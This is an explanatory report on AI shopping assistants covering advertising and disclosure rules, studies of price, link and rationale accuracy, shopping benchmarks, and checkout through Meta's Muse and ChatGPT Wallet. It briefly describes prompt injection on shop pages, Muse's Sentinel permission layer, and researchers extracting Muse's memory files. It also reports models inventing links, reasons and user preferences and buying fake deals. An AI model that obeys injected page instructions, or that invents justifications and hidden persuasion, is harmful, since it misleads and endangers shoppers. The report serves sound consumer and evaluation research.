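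The case for advertising seems strong for a labelled ad beneath an independent answer, but much weaker for persuasion within the answer, which free access doesn't require. However, the most defensible ads may also be worth the least to advertisers. In the book experiment, position alone barely changed what people chose, while persuasion led them to choose the advertised books at nearly three times the search page's rate. A company under pressure to pay for its computers would have a reason to move from separate ads towards persuasion within answers.

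Honest labels may also have a drawback. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an ad for a product that users were looking for made them trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. That reaction is reasonable, but it gives companies an incentive to make their labels easy to miss.

### What the law requires

The main US law here is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and has long treated an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent content. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) concludes that chatbot companies must explicitly mark where they insert ads.

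The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the agency applies the law to recommendations, cover commissions more directly. Someone who recommends a product should clearly disclose any connection to the seller that people wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the recommendation. For example, a blogger who earns a commission from a link to a jacket has to tell readers. The same reasoning would suggest that Meta AI should tell shoppers about any commission on its picks, though a chatbot is an unusual kind of endorser and the point seems largely untested.

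A transaction fee is harder to classify. Shoppers probably expect a company that handles a sale to charge the shop, but they may not expect the fee to influence which shop the agent recommends. If the fee did influence that, the case for disclosure would be much stronger.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies make money from users' engagement. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers, not shopping, and the orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

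British rules now matter to Meta as well, because it launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026 (Clifton, 2026, *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*). The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices, including paid promotion disguised as editorial content. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The UK's advertising code also requires ads to be easy to recognise as ads.

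*Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that regulators had warned of risks to consumers before the launch. Meta then revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA. *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the CMA did not specify which clauses had changed, so British shoppers can't tell whether the changes related to paid recommendations.

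## Whether the prices and explanations are right

A tool that takes no money from sellers can still get its facts wrong. Suppose the shopper who wants a hooded puffer jacket under $200 gets a card for one at $180, with a link to a shop and a short explanation that it has a detachable hood and is warm enough for a New York winter. The price, the link, the detail about the hood or the claim about warmth could each be wrong even if the rest is right.

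| Part of the card | What the shopper finds | A likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The jacket costs $220 | The merchant's feed is out of date, or the tool picked up a sale price that has ended |
| Stock | The shop has sold out | The last jacket went after the most recent update |
| Size or variant | Only the yellow XS costs $180 | One product record covers several versions |
| Specification | There is no hood | The model misread the page or guessed at a missing detail |
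| Link | An error page, another jacket or a fake shop | The model garbled the address, or its search returned a copycat site |
| Reason | Nothing on the page supports the claim about warmth | The model wrote the reason after choosing, using the shopper's own words |

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes several of these causes. Other companies supply many of the prices, and a merchant's changes can take a while to reach ChatGPT. The first price a user sees typically comes from the first merchant on the list, which may not be the cheapest. ChatGPT may also rewrite product titles to make them easier to read. This helps with a 30-word title, but the rewrite could drop the word that distinguishes the hooded version of a product from the plain one.

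### How often chatbots get prices wrong

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, published a large test in September 2026. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company put 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. Of the 913 answers about prices that it could verify, 85% matched the current listed price.

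When prices were wrong, the median error was $300. *Study* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". Many of the products were expensive, so a $300 error is proportionally smaller than it would be for a jacket. But if slightly old feeds were the main problem, there would probably be many small errors too. Large errors seem more likely to come from pricing the wrong product, such as a 77-inch television instead of the 65-inch one.

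Product.ai found a repeatable factual conflict in the answers to 86% of its questions. The headline of Cawley's article wrongly presents this as an 86% error rate. Each question received about 40 answers, so a question could count toward the 86% even if most of its answers were right. Product.ai also has a business interest in showing that chatbots need checking.

Among the paid versions, the rate of what Product.ai calls costly errors was 14% for Perplexity, 17% for ChatGPT, 21% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. The free version of Claude had a much higher rate than the paid one, at 44%, while the free version of Gemini was about the same, at 56%. Product.ai did not test Meta AI.

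Some errors start on the merchant's site. BeSeenByAI, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots, examined 1,101 pricing pages and found that about a third showed no price to an automated reader, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). Some companies left the price out on purpose. On other pages, the price appeared only after the browser ran extra code, which a simple page reader doesn't do.

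BeSeenByAI then chose 136 sites where it could find no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each brand cost. They gave a price in 78.5% of their answers. These prices weren't necessarily wrong, because a review site may have had the right one, but the chatbots rarely let a missing price stop them from answering. The researchers also checked by hand the 38 sites for which the chatbots seemed to disagree:

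- In 17 cases, the chatbots had compared different plans or billing periods.
- In 10, at least one had the wrong number for the right company.
- In 6, one had confused the brand with another business of the same name.
- The other 5 were four near-identical prices and one mistake by the researchers.

Fewer than half of the apparent disagreements were therefore plain errors. Most jacket shops do show their prices, but the same problem could affect other details. If a product record doesn't mention a hood, a model may guess whether the jacket has one instead of indicating that the information is missing.

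### Correct prices that are still too high

A price can match the shop's page and still be a bad deal. The research company Productrise ran the same shopping queries through Google's AI Mode and ordinary Google search on the same days in August 2026. When the same product appeared in both, the prices differed 38.1% of the time, and AI Mode had the higher price in 68.4% of those cases, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI Mode and Search call for distinct commerce strategies*. *AI Mode shows the same products at prices 21.6% higher* (Fernandez, 2026) gives that figure as the average gap in the main price shown. At that rate, a jacket that costs $150 in ordinary search would appear at about $182 in AI Mode.

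AI Mode may still have quoted each shop's price correctly. Two shops can charge different prices for the same jacket, and the tool may have listed the more expensive shop first, perhaps because that shop had the jacket in stock. An auditor who only compares each card with its source page would miss the price difference.

Pack sizes can also hide a better price, which matters more for batteries than for jackets. Wadi and Ma, whose shopping experiments also measured the effect of rank, tested whether eight models would find the lowest price per unit. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* that the models did worse when their instructions were vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost. Opening a page takes a real tool time and computing power, which is some reason for it to open fewer.

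### Bad links and fake deals

*AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for shopping on the web, includes a manual review of errors. The review found that models that searched the web often produced broken product links. They dropped characters from an address or made up part of it, including the code that identifies a product on Amazon. A company can largely prevent this by having ordinary software copy the link from the product record instead of having the model write it.

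A working link can lead to a scam, which can be worse than a broken link. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as copies of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands seemed the most exposed. Podqi asked about shops, though, and someone who asks for a jacket may see fewer risky sites.

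Models can also accept a bad offer that appears on the page itself. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. A card for such a deal could match its page perfectly, so a suspiciously low price needs further checking even after the shopper has confirmed it on the page.

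### OpenAI's product accuracy scores

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's shopping research in November 2025, it published results from an internal test. The test used difficult requests with many requirements, such as price, colour and material, and OpenAI scored each answer on product accuracy.

ChatGPT's shopping research scored 64%, compared with 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 37% for ChatGPT Search, according to the full set of figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products*. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) also gives 64%. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Adds Shopping Research For Product Discovery* gives 52% for the new tool, but that score belongs to GPT-5-Thinking-mini, the model that OpenAI trained further to make shopping research. The extra training therefore seems to have added about 12 percentage points, enough to put a small model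 ahead of the larger GPT-5-Thinking. Even so, more than a third of the products that shopping research recommended failed at least one requirement.

OpenAI calculates product accuracy for each answer separately, which can matter when answers differ in length. Suppose one answer recommends one suitable jacket, and another recommends nine jackets, of which three are suitable. The average accuracy of the two answers is 67%, but only 4 of the 10 jackets, or 40%, are suitable. Leaving out other suitable jackets also doesn't lower the score, so a tool that recommends only one safe choice can score 100%.

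OpenAI ran the test itself and did not say in its announcement how many requests it used or who judged the answers. The scores are also more than a year old. In March 2026, OpenAI said it had improved product coverage, relevance and speed, according to TechInformed, but it does not appear to have published a newer product accuracy score.

### Why many requirements are hard

A tool can be quite reliable on each requirement and still fail often on the whole request. Suppose the shopper wants a jacket that has a hood, costs less than $200, comes in black, is in stock in size L and contains no down. If a recommended jacket meets each requirement with a probability of 0.9, and the five are independent, the probability that it meets all of them is:

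0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

So about four in ten recommendations would fail at least one requirement. With three requirements, 73% of the jackets would pass, and with ten, only 35% would. For 90% of the jackets to meet all five requirements, the tool would need to get each one right about 98% of the time.

The same calculation helps interpret OpenAI's scores. If every request in its test had five independent requirements, a product accuracy of 37% would correspond to meeting each requirement about 82% of the time, and 64% to about 91%. OpenAI has not said how many requirements each request had, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest improvement on individual requirements can produce a large improvement in product accuracy.

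Real errors are rarely independent. If the tool opens the page for the wrong jacket, it may get the hood, the colour and the filling wrong together. Errors that cluster like this affect fewer jackets. The share of jackets meeting all five requirements would be 90% if errors always occurred together, and 50% if no jacket had more than one.

### Independent benchmarks

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores than OpenAI did. The researchers, who work at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, built 145 tasks about real products on the open web with help from 35 experts. Some requirements are only implied. For example, a request for a rice cooker for three or four people calls for a capacity of about three litres. For one question about a gaming mouse, the team collected 34 candidates and found that only three met every requirement.

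GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82%, well short of human experts. These figures don't mean that the models were nearly four times worse than ChatGPT's shopping research. Tou and colleagues removed questions that most of the tested systems answered correctly, along with those that had more than ten right answers. They also used a stricter measure, called F1, which combines two things:

- **Precision** is the share of the recommended products that are on the experts' list.
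- **Recall** is the share of the experts' list that the tool recommended.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts list eight suitable jackets and a tool recommends four, two of which are on the list. The tool's precision is 50% and its recall is 25%, so its F1 is 33%. The tool would score 50% on OpenAI's measure, as long as the list includes every suitable jacket.

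Tou and colleagues also report the average share of requirements that each recommended product meets. A jacket that meets four out of five requirements counts as 0.8 on this measure and as zero for product accuracy. The tool in the earlier calculation, which has a 0.9 chance of meeting each requirement, would score 90% on average share and 59% on product accuracy, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

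Scoring against a fixed list of right answers can also penalize a tool for finding a good product that isn't on the list. *EComAgentBench* (2026) examined 17 cases in which GPT-5.4 recommended something other than the target product and an automated judge still approved it. The researchers rechecked all 161 requirements involved and found that all 17 products were valid alternatives.

Scoring is easier with a closed collection of products. *ShoppingBench* (2025) tested 17 agents on 3,310 instructions in a collection of more than 2.5 million products. Tou and colleagues object that this leaves out the conflicting information that tools find on the web. The objection seems fair, because a tool that scores well in a closed collection might still fail to recognise an old price on someone's blog.

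Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping Companion*, tested whether models could use preferences from earlier conversations when choosing among 1.2 million real products. Even GPT-5 succeeded less than 70% of the time. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, found two main causes of failure. Models invented user preferences, which caused errors in later steps, and they didn't check products carefully enough against the requirements. The second problem looks easier to fix, since a tool can compare each product with the request again before showing it.

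*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) covers eight models that anyone can download. Across 100 trials each, they ended with exactly the right products in the cart 30% to 57% of the time. The model that most often achieved the shopper's goal did so in 66% of trials but had exactly the right cart in only 49%, because it tended to buy too much. Two models made up product attributes much more often than the others, but their numbers were no less reliable, so a test that only checked prices would have missed the difference.

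### A Meta model in Visa's test

None of these tests covered Meta AI's shopping mode. The closest evidence is a benchmark that Visa (2026) published on 5 November, which included a Meta model. Visa gave 22 models 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television, with three attempts at each. Another AI played the customer and volunteered only some of its requirements. To pass, the model had to find out the rest by asking, then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if nothing fitted.

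The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, and the best two passed 82.2%. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) identifies those two as a Gemini model and the "Wonder version" of Meta's. The Meta model is probably Muse Wonder, one of two models the company released in October, according to *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* (PYMNTS, 2026). A Claude agent came third with 76%, and OpenAI's best scored 64%.

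This is a good result for Meta, though each model had only 45 attempts. Meta's model passed 37 (82.2%) and Claude passed 34 (76%), a difference of three. The result also may not apply to shopping mode, which may use a different model from the one in Visa's test. Shopping mode also has its own product data, which may be better or worse than Visa's.

The models were inconsistent: overall, they passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 57.2% chance of passing, the figure would have been 19%, so some combinations of model and task were reliably easier than others. Even so, one good experience with a shopping tool doesn't guarantee that the next will go as well.

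Of the failed attempts, 54% still ended in a purchase. So in about 23% of all attempts, a model bought something unsuitable or bought without finding out everything it needed to know. In a carousel, the same mistake would only produce a bad card, which the shopper can ignore.

### Reasons that the product page doesn't support

Even if the tool is right about a jacket's price and hood, its explanation for recommending the jacket may be wrong. A model can easily write a convincing reason for a jacket it knows little about, because it can take most of that reason from the shopper's request. If a shopper mentions New York winters, the model will probably describe whichever jacket it recommends as "ideal for New York winters".

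*AgenticShop* describes cases in which models made up product links and then wrote detailed explanations for those products, using what the prompt told them about the user. In other cases the link worked, but the model described a product as within budget when its price was over the limit. An explanation may be most persuasive when the model has the least information about the product, since it can still repeat what the shopper asked for.

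OpenAI's help page includes a milder example. ChatGPT generates labels such as "Budget-friendly", and the label might only mean that reviewers often mention good value. OpenAI doesn't verify those reviews. A shopper could reasonably think the label means the jacket is one of the cheapest, which it may not be.

ShoppingComp measures explanations by rationale validity, the share of reasons that are factually correct and logically sound. A judge looks at every pair of a product and a requirement. If a tool recommends four jackets for a request with five requirements, there are 20 pairs, and 17 valid reasons would give a score of 85%.

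The reason a model gives for a recommendation may be true of the product but have had no effect on the choice. For example, a model might pick the first jacket on a list because it is first, then correctly say that it has a hood when explaining the choice. To test this, a user can paste a list of jackets into a new chat, ask for the best one and note the main reason given. They can then remove that feature from the winning jacket's description and ask again in another new chat. Both versions should be repeated several times. If the same jacket keeps winning for a different reason each time, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive.

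Researchers have studied the accuracy of prices and explanations much less than they have studied how to find products. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the explanation of recommendations "under-explored" in shopping assistants. For most shoppers, whether a stated reason is true matters more than whether it caused the tool's choice. The cause matters to an auditor who suspects that a tool favours certain sellers and wants to know whether its explanations would reveal that bias.

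### An audit of 50 cards

Suppose an auditor sends Meta AI ten requests, each with five requirements, and checks the first five cards in each answer. Of the 50 cards, 32 meet every requirement, so the tool's product accuracy is 64%. A standard formula gives the uncertainty:

0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50) = 0.64 ± 0.13

The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 77%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the tool's true accuracy. The 64% estimate matches OpenAI's score for shopping research, but the interval also includes 52%, the score of the model OpenAI started from, so fifty cards are too few to distinguish a tool that is 64% accurate from one that is 52% accurate.

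The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the cards as independent. Cards from the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the tool overlooks the word "hood", for example, all five jackets may lack one. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if cards from the same request are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With five cards per request, the variance grows by a factor of:

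1 + (5 − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The 50 cards then provide about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 44% to 84%. Adding requests would therefore help the auditor more than checking more cards from the same ten. Checking one randomly chosen card from each of 50 requests would take about as long as checking the original 50 cards and would bring the interval back to 51% to 77%.

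Comparing two tools takes much more work. An auditor would need about 265 independent cards from each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 64% and 52%. Sending both tools the same requests can reduce this number, because some of the variation comes from the requests.

The auditor should write down the requirements before seeing any results, including whether the $200 covers delivery. It's also best to open each shop's page within minutes of the answer and save a copy of both, because prices change. Some details will be impossible to confirm from the shop's page. If four of the 18 failing cards failed only for that reason, the tool's accuracy is between 64% and 72%, before accounting for sampling error.

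Recording the type of each error helps show what to fix. If most of the 18 cards had old prices, the company needs fresher data, but if most of the jackets lacked a hood, the problem is in the model or the product records.

An auditor with hundreds of cards may want a language model to check them, but such judges make mistakes too. In ShoppingComp, the automated product judge agreed with people on only 81% of individual requirements. *PACEShop* (2026) tests a judge by taking sound shopping answers, adding known faults to some of them and checking whether the judge finds the faults. An auditor could do the same on a small scale by changing the price on ten correct cards and mixing them in with the rest.

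### What a shopper should check first

Few people will check 50 cards to buy one jacket. One card takes a few minutes, and a sensible order can save most of them:

1. Open the link and read the web address. If the shop is unfamiliar, find the brand's own site through a separate search and see whether it names that shop as a seller.
2. Select the right size and colour. This shows whether the jacket is in stock, and the price may change with the selection.
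3. Compare the full price with the limit. A $180 jacket with $25 delivery costs $205.
4. Look for each essential feature on the page, starting with the one that would rule the jacket out.
5. Look for support for the tool's reasons, and consider whether the jacket is still attractive without any that the page doesn't support.
6. Search for the same jacket in at least one other shop.

Checking the link comes first because a fake shop can show any price and any amount of stock. Someone choosing among several cards can do the first three steps for each and save the slower steps for the jackets that remain. With a used jacket on Facebook Marketplace, it makes sense to ask the seller first whether it is still available.

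## From recommendation to purchase

After a shopper chooses a jacket, someone has to select the size, enter an address and pay. In the March test, Meta's shopping research tool used click-out, so shoppers did this themselves on the merchant's site. The alternatives are in-chat checkout and purchase by a shopping agent.

| | Click-out | In-chat checkout | Purchase by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the order | The shopper, on the merchant's site | The shopper, in the chat | The agent, usually with the shopper's approval |
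| Who holds the card details | The merchant's payment company | Usually a payment company that works with the chatbot | A digital wallet, which can give the shop a substitute card number |
| Who the seller is | The merchant | Usually the merchant | Usually the merchant |
| Who handles returns | The merchant | Usually the merchant | Usually the merchant, sometimes with extra cover from the wallet |
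| What the merchant learns | The order and what the shopper looked at on its site | The order, but little about the search that led to it | The order, and perhaps what the agent looked at |

A shopper whose jacket arrives with a broken zip will therefore usually have to contact the shop, even if Meta AI or Muse recommended the jacket. The purchase method makes more difference to the merchant. When a customer clicks through to its site, the shop can show them matching gloves, offer a loyalty card and see which other jackets they considered. It may not be able to do any of this when the order comes through a chatbot.

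### The rise and fall of Instant Checkout

OpenAI tried in-chat checkout well before Meta's test. It launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025) and withdrew the original version less than six months later.

OpenAI said on 24 March 2026 that Instant Checkout did not offer "the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart introduced an app inside ChatGPT where customers could link their Walmart accounts, use Walmart's loyalty scheme and pay through its payment system. Customers of Shopify merchants would pay on the shop's own site, which is still a click-out, although it may not feel like one because the site opened in a browser within ChatGPT.

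Another possible reason, based on Walmart's results, is that shoppers are less likely to buy inside a chatbot. Danker, the Walmart executive, told WIRED that conversion rates were three times lower when shoppers checked out inside ChatGPT than when they were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*. A conversion rate is the share of shoppers who go on to buy. If 9% bought after being sent to the website, about 3% would have bought in the chat.

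This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the two checkouts handled different products. Suppose 9% of people who look at toothpaste buy it and 3% of people who look at televisions buy one, whichever checkout they use. If the chat sold only televisions and the website only toothpaste, the website's purchase rate would be three times the chat's even though the checkout made no difference. The shoppers may have differed too, since someone who opens Walmart's website may already be more interested in buying.

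A better test would offer everyone the same jacket at the same price and randomly assign shoppers to one checkout or the other. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of the gap Instant Checkout caused. It probably caused some of the gap, because people who can't use their saved addresses or loyalty points have a reason to go elsewhere. This would also fit OpenAI's explanation about flexibility.

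Some other retailers were still pursuing in-chat checkout. Axios reported in the same article that Gap was making its products available to buy directly in Gemini, and that Sephora planned to add a checkout to its ChatGPT app later.

### How Muse buys

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop, send emails, book travel and negotiate bills. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's cloud, and has its own web browser. People give it instructions in the Muse app or on WhatsApp.

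A second program, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel allows it. Axios reported at the launch that Sentinel can allow a proposed action, block it or prompt the user.

Sentinel could help if a shop's page contains a prompt injection, such as an instruction to email the shopper's address to a stranger. Even if Muse tried to send the email, Sentinel could block it. It is less likely to prevent a bad choice of jacket, such as one without a hood, because Meta describes Sentinel as a control on access and permissions.

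CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！* reports that soon after launch, researchers found a serious flaw that let other programs on a user's device control the agent. Others got Muse to reveal its file system, including memory files stored as plain text. Meta replied that Muse runs in an isolated machine, and that seeing these files did not mean anyone had accessed its infrastructure or other users' data.

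Muse needs the shopper's approval before each purchase, but it does much of the preparation without it. According to a Meta design document described by PPC Land, people who see an approval request at every step learn to approve everything. Muse therefore browses freely and stops before actions that are hard to undo. This seems sensible, but it makes the final request more important, because it may be the first time the shopper sees exactly what Muse is about to order.

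Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, there are two routes:

- **Direct checkout.** More than 1 million businesses accept Link. At these, Muse can pay with whichever method the shopper has saved there.
- **A single-use card.** At other shops, Link creates a virtual card number for the approved purchase, and Muse enters it at the checkout as a person would.

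Either way, the shopper approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the real card details. Stripe can also limit an agent's payment by amount, currency and merchant, according to its April description of the wallet, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Per-transaction human approval for agent spend*. A stolen card number that worked only for one $190 order at one shop would be of little use to a thief.

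According to PPC Land, Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code on launch day, found a third route for Shopify's shops. He also found that users could decline all three and go to the merchant's website, so they can have Muse find a jacket without having it make the purchase.

Meta says Link adds some protection after the sale, listing free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops, no-fee returns and a return guarantee on "eligible purchases". PPC Land found a Link help page with limits of £500 for damage, loss and theft, £250 for no-fee returns, £500 for price drops and £1,000 for refunds. But those limits are in pounds, Muse had launched only in the United States, and the page carried a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. American shoppers should therefore check the terms for their own purchase rather than rely on these figures.

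### One jacket, from request to receipt

The following purchase is invented, but it follows Meta's and Stripe's descriptions of how Muse works.

1. **The request.** The shopper asks Muse for a black puffer jacket with a hood, in size L, for less than $200 including delivery.
2. **The search.** Muse looks for jackets in its browser or in Shopify's product catalogue. Kaziukėnas considered the browser slower and more fragile, but able to reach almost any shop.
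3. **The choice.** Muse suggests three jackets, and the shopper picks one that costs $165.
4. **The basket.** Muse selects the size and colour and enters the delivery address. The shop adds $10 for delivery and $15 in tax, which makes the total $190.
5. **The approval.** Muse shows the total with buttons to allow or deny the purchase. If the shopper denies it, Link doesn't release a payment.
6. **The payment.** This shop doesn't accept Link, so Link creates a single-use card for the order. Muse enters the number without seeing the shopper's real one.
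7. **The receipt.** The shop confirms the order and becomes responsible for sending the jacket. Muse adds the purchase to its activity log, which the shopper can check against the shop's confirmation.

The shop has the shopper's address and an order for one jacket. It may not know that the shopper rejected two others, or why. It also may not know that software placed the order, because Muse fills in the same form as a person. Brent Peterson, who writes about shopping by AI agents, objected that this "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years", according to PPC Land. So a shop's fraud checks might reject a genuine order.

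Meta is trying to reduce this problem. Osmonbekov reports that the company is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how shoppers' agents deal securely with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expected adoption to be "uneven" because some businesses don't want to give up their relationship with customers. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that Amazon has already blocked Muse and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November.

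### Shop Pay and new countries

Meta promised at launch that Muse would soon support Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, which stores shoppers' cards and addresses. On 22 September, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported that Muse users would be able to pay this way across Shopify's shops. On 1 October, *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) still described the feature as upcoming.

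On 28 September, Shopify also began letting AI agents working in a shopper's browser change the delivery option, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, points out that merchants didn't have to turn this on and that Shopify's documentation doesn't describe a way to turn it off. It isn't clear that Muse uses this route, since its browser runs in Meta's cloud. But small shops may start to receive orders from agents without having decided to accept them.

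Muse had reached Canada by 26 September, when a Toronto man used it to sell a keyboard. But when Stripe announced Link payments through Muse, it offered them only to US consumers, so Canadians may not have had the same ways to pay.

The UK launch followed on 24 November. Muse had eight retail partners there, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer, Sainsbury's and Currys, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). AiSeek describes payment through Link and Shop Pay at participating Shopify retailers, which may not include all eight partners. Purchases still need the user's approval. Muse launched in Brazil in early December.

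### Google's checkout and ChatGPT Wallet

Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol on 11 January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The protocol is a shared set of rules that lets an AI system and a shop exchange order details. Buying a Gap jacket in Gemini is closer to in-chat checkout than to sending an agent around the web, although this kind of purchase is often called agentic checkout.

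Google has since extended the protocol to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and to hotels and food delivery, according to PPC Land. It also brought the checkout to ordinary search results. The main limit may be the number of shops that support the protocol. In May, four months after Google introduced it, a scan of more than 3 million websites found only 26 that had published its files. That count is now more than six months old.

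OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which works with its personal agents, called dots. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chaya Nayak calling the wallet "the next step" after helping people find products.

The shopper adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the chosen card, then approve the order with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network supplies a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that shops keep control of prices, delivery and returns, while shoppers keep their card's rewards and its protection for eligible disputes.

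OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Muse had hidden card details since September, so the claim to be first depends on the security check. Unlike an "Allow" button, a fingerprint check prevents a child who picks up an unlocked phone from approving an order, but it won't help a shopper notice that a jacket is the wrong size.

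| | Who can use it | How the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | People in countries where Meta has launched it, although payment options vary | Link, or Shop Pay where available, after approval in the chat |
| Google's checkout | Shoppers at participating merchants in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom | In Gemini or Google Search |
| ChatGPT Wallet | US ChatGPT Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with an eligible US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card | A substitute card number, after a security check |

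The wallet also avoids one weakness of Instant Checkout, because businesses can accept its payments with their existing systems. They still have to give the agent access and recognise its purchases as legitimate. OpenAI published a guide for businesses on how to do both.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a time period. This would be convenient for someone who buys the same coffee every month, but with a jacket it would remove the shopper's chance to notice a mistake before the purchase.

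### How many people buy this way

Muse was popular from the start. On 22 September it ranked first in Apple's App Store, with ChatGPT second, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. On the 21 October earnings call, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. Fortune's headline reported this as 10 million who had "used" it. About a quarter of those who set it up, roughly 2.5 million people, used it daily, and shopping was the most common use.

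Outside estimates are broadly consistent with these figures. Research company Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 10.2 million US downloads in its first 40 days and that 30% of US users were still active after a week, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported more than 4 million weekly users, more than 3 million of whom gave Muse at least one instruction, based on internal data from a few weeks after launch.

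Meta also promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in early October, up from 23% in September. Some of those 10 million people probably installed it because they kept seeing ads for it, and never bought anything.

The number of buyers is less certain. 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈* reports Zuckerberg as saying that more than a quarter of users order through Muse. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, gives that figure as a share of "engaged" users. A quarter would be 2.5 million buyers if it refers to everyone who set up Muse, or 1 million if it refers to the 4 million weekly users.

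The average purchase of more than $200 doesn't show that people typically trust Muse with that much. Nine purchases of $50 and one flight for $1,600 would average $205.

Stated trust in AI shopping is much lower. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Vogue Business survey in which only 31% of respondents said they would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste and purchase history. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72% said they would not share card details. Most respondents had never used AI to buy clothes or beauty products, so many of them were judging something they hadn't tried. Sataua doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions.

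The survey doesn't contradict the download figures. Ten million people are less than 3% of the population of the United States and Canada, so Muse could grow a lot while most people still refused to use it. If 31% of people are willing to let an agent shop, that is far more than Muse has attracted. Installing a free app also takes much less trust than buying something with it.

The question about card details may not fit Muse very well either. Someone who would never type a card number into a chatbot might be happy to use Link, which hides the number from the agent. Zuckerberg said Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, had never seen so much activity from another service, so at least some Muse users are willing to connect their finances.

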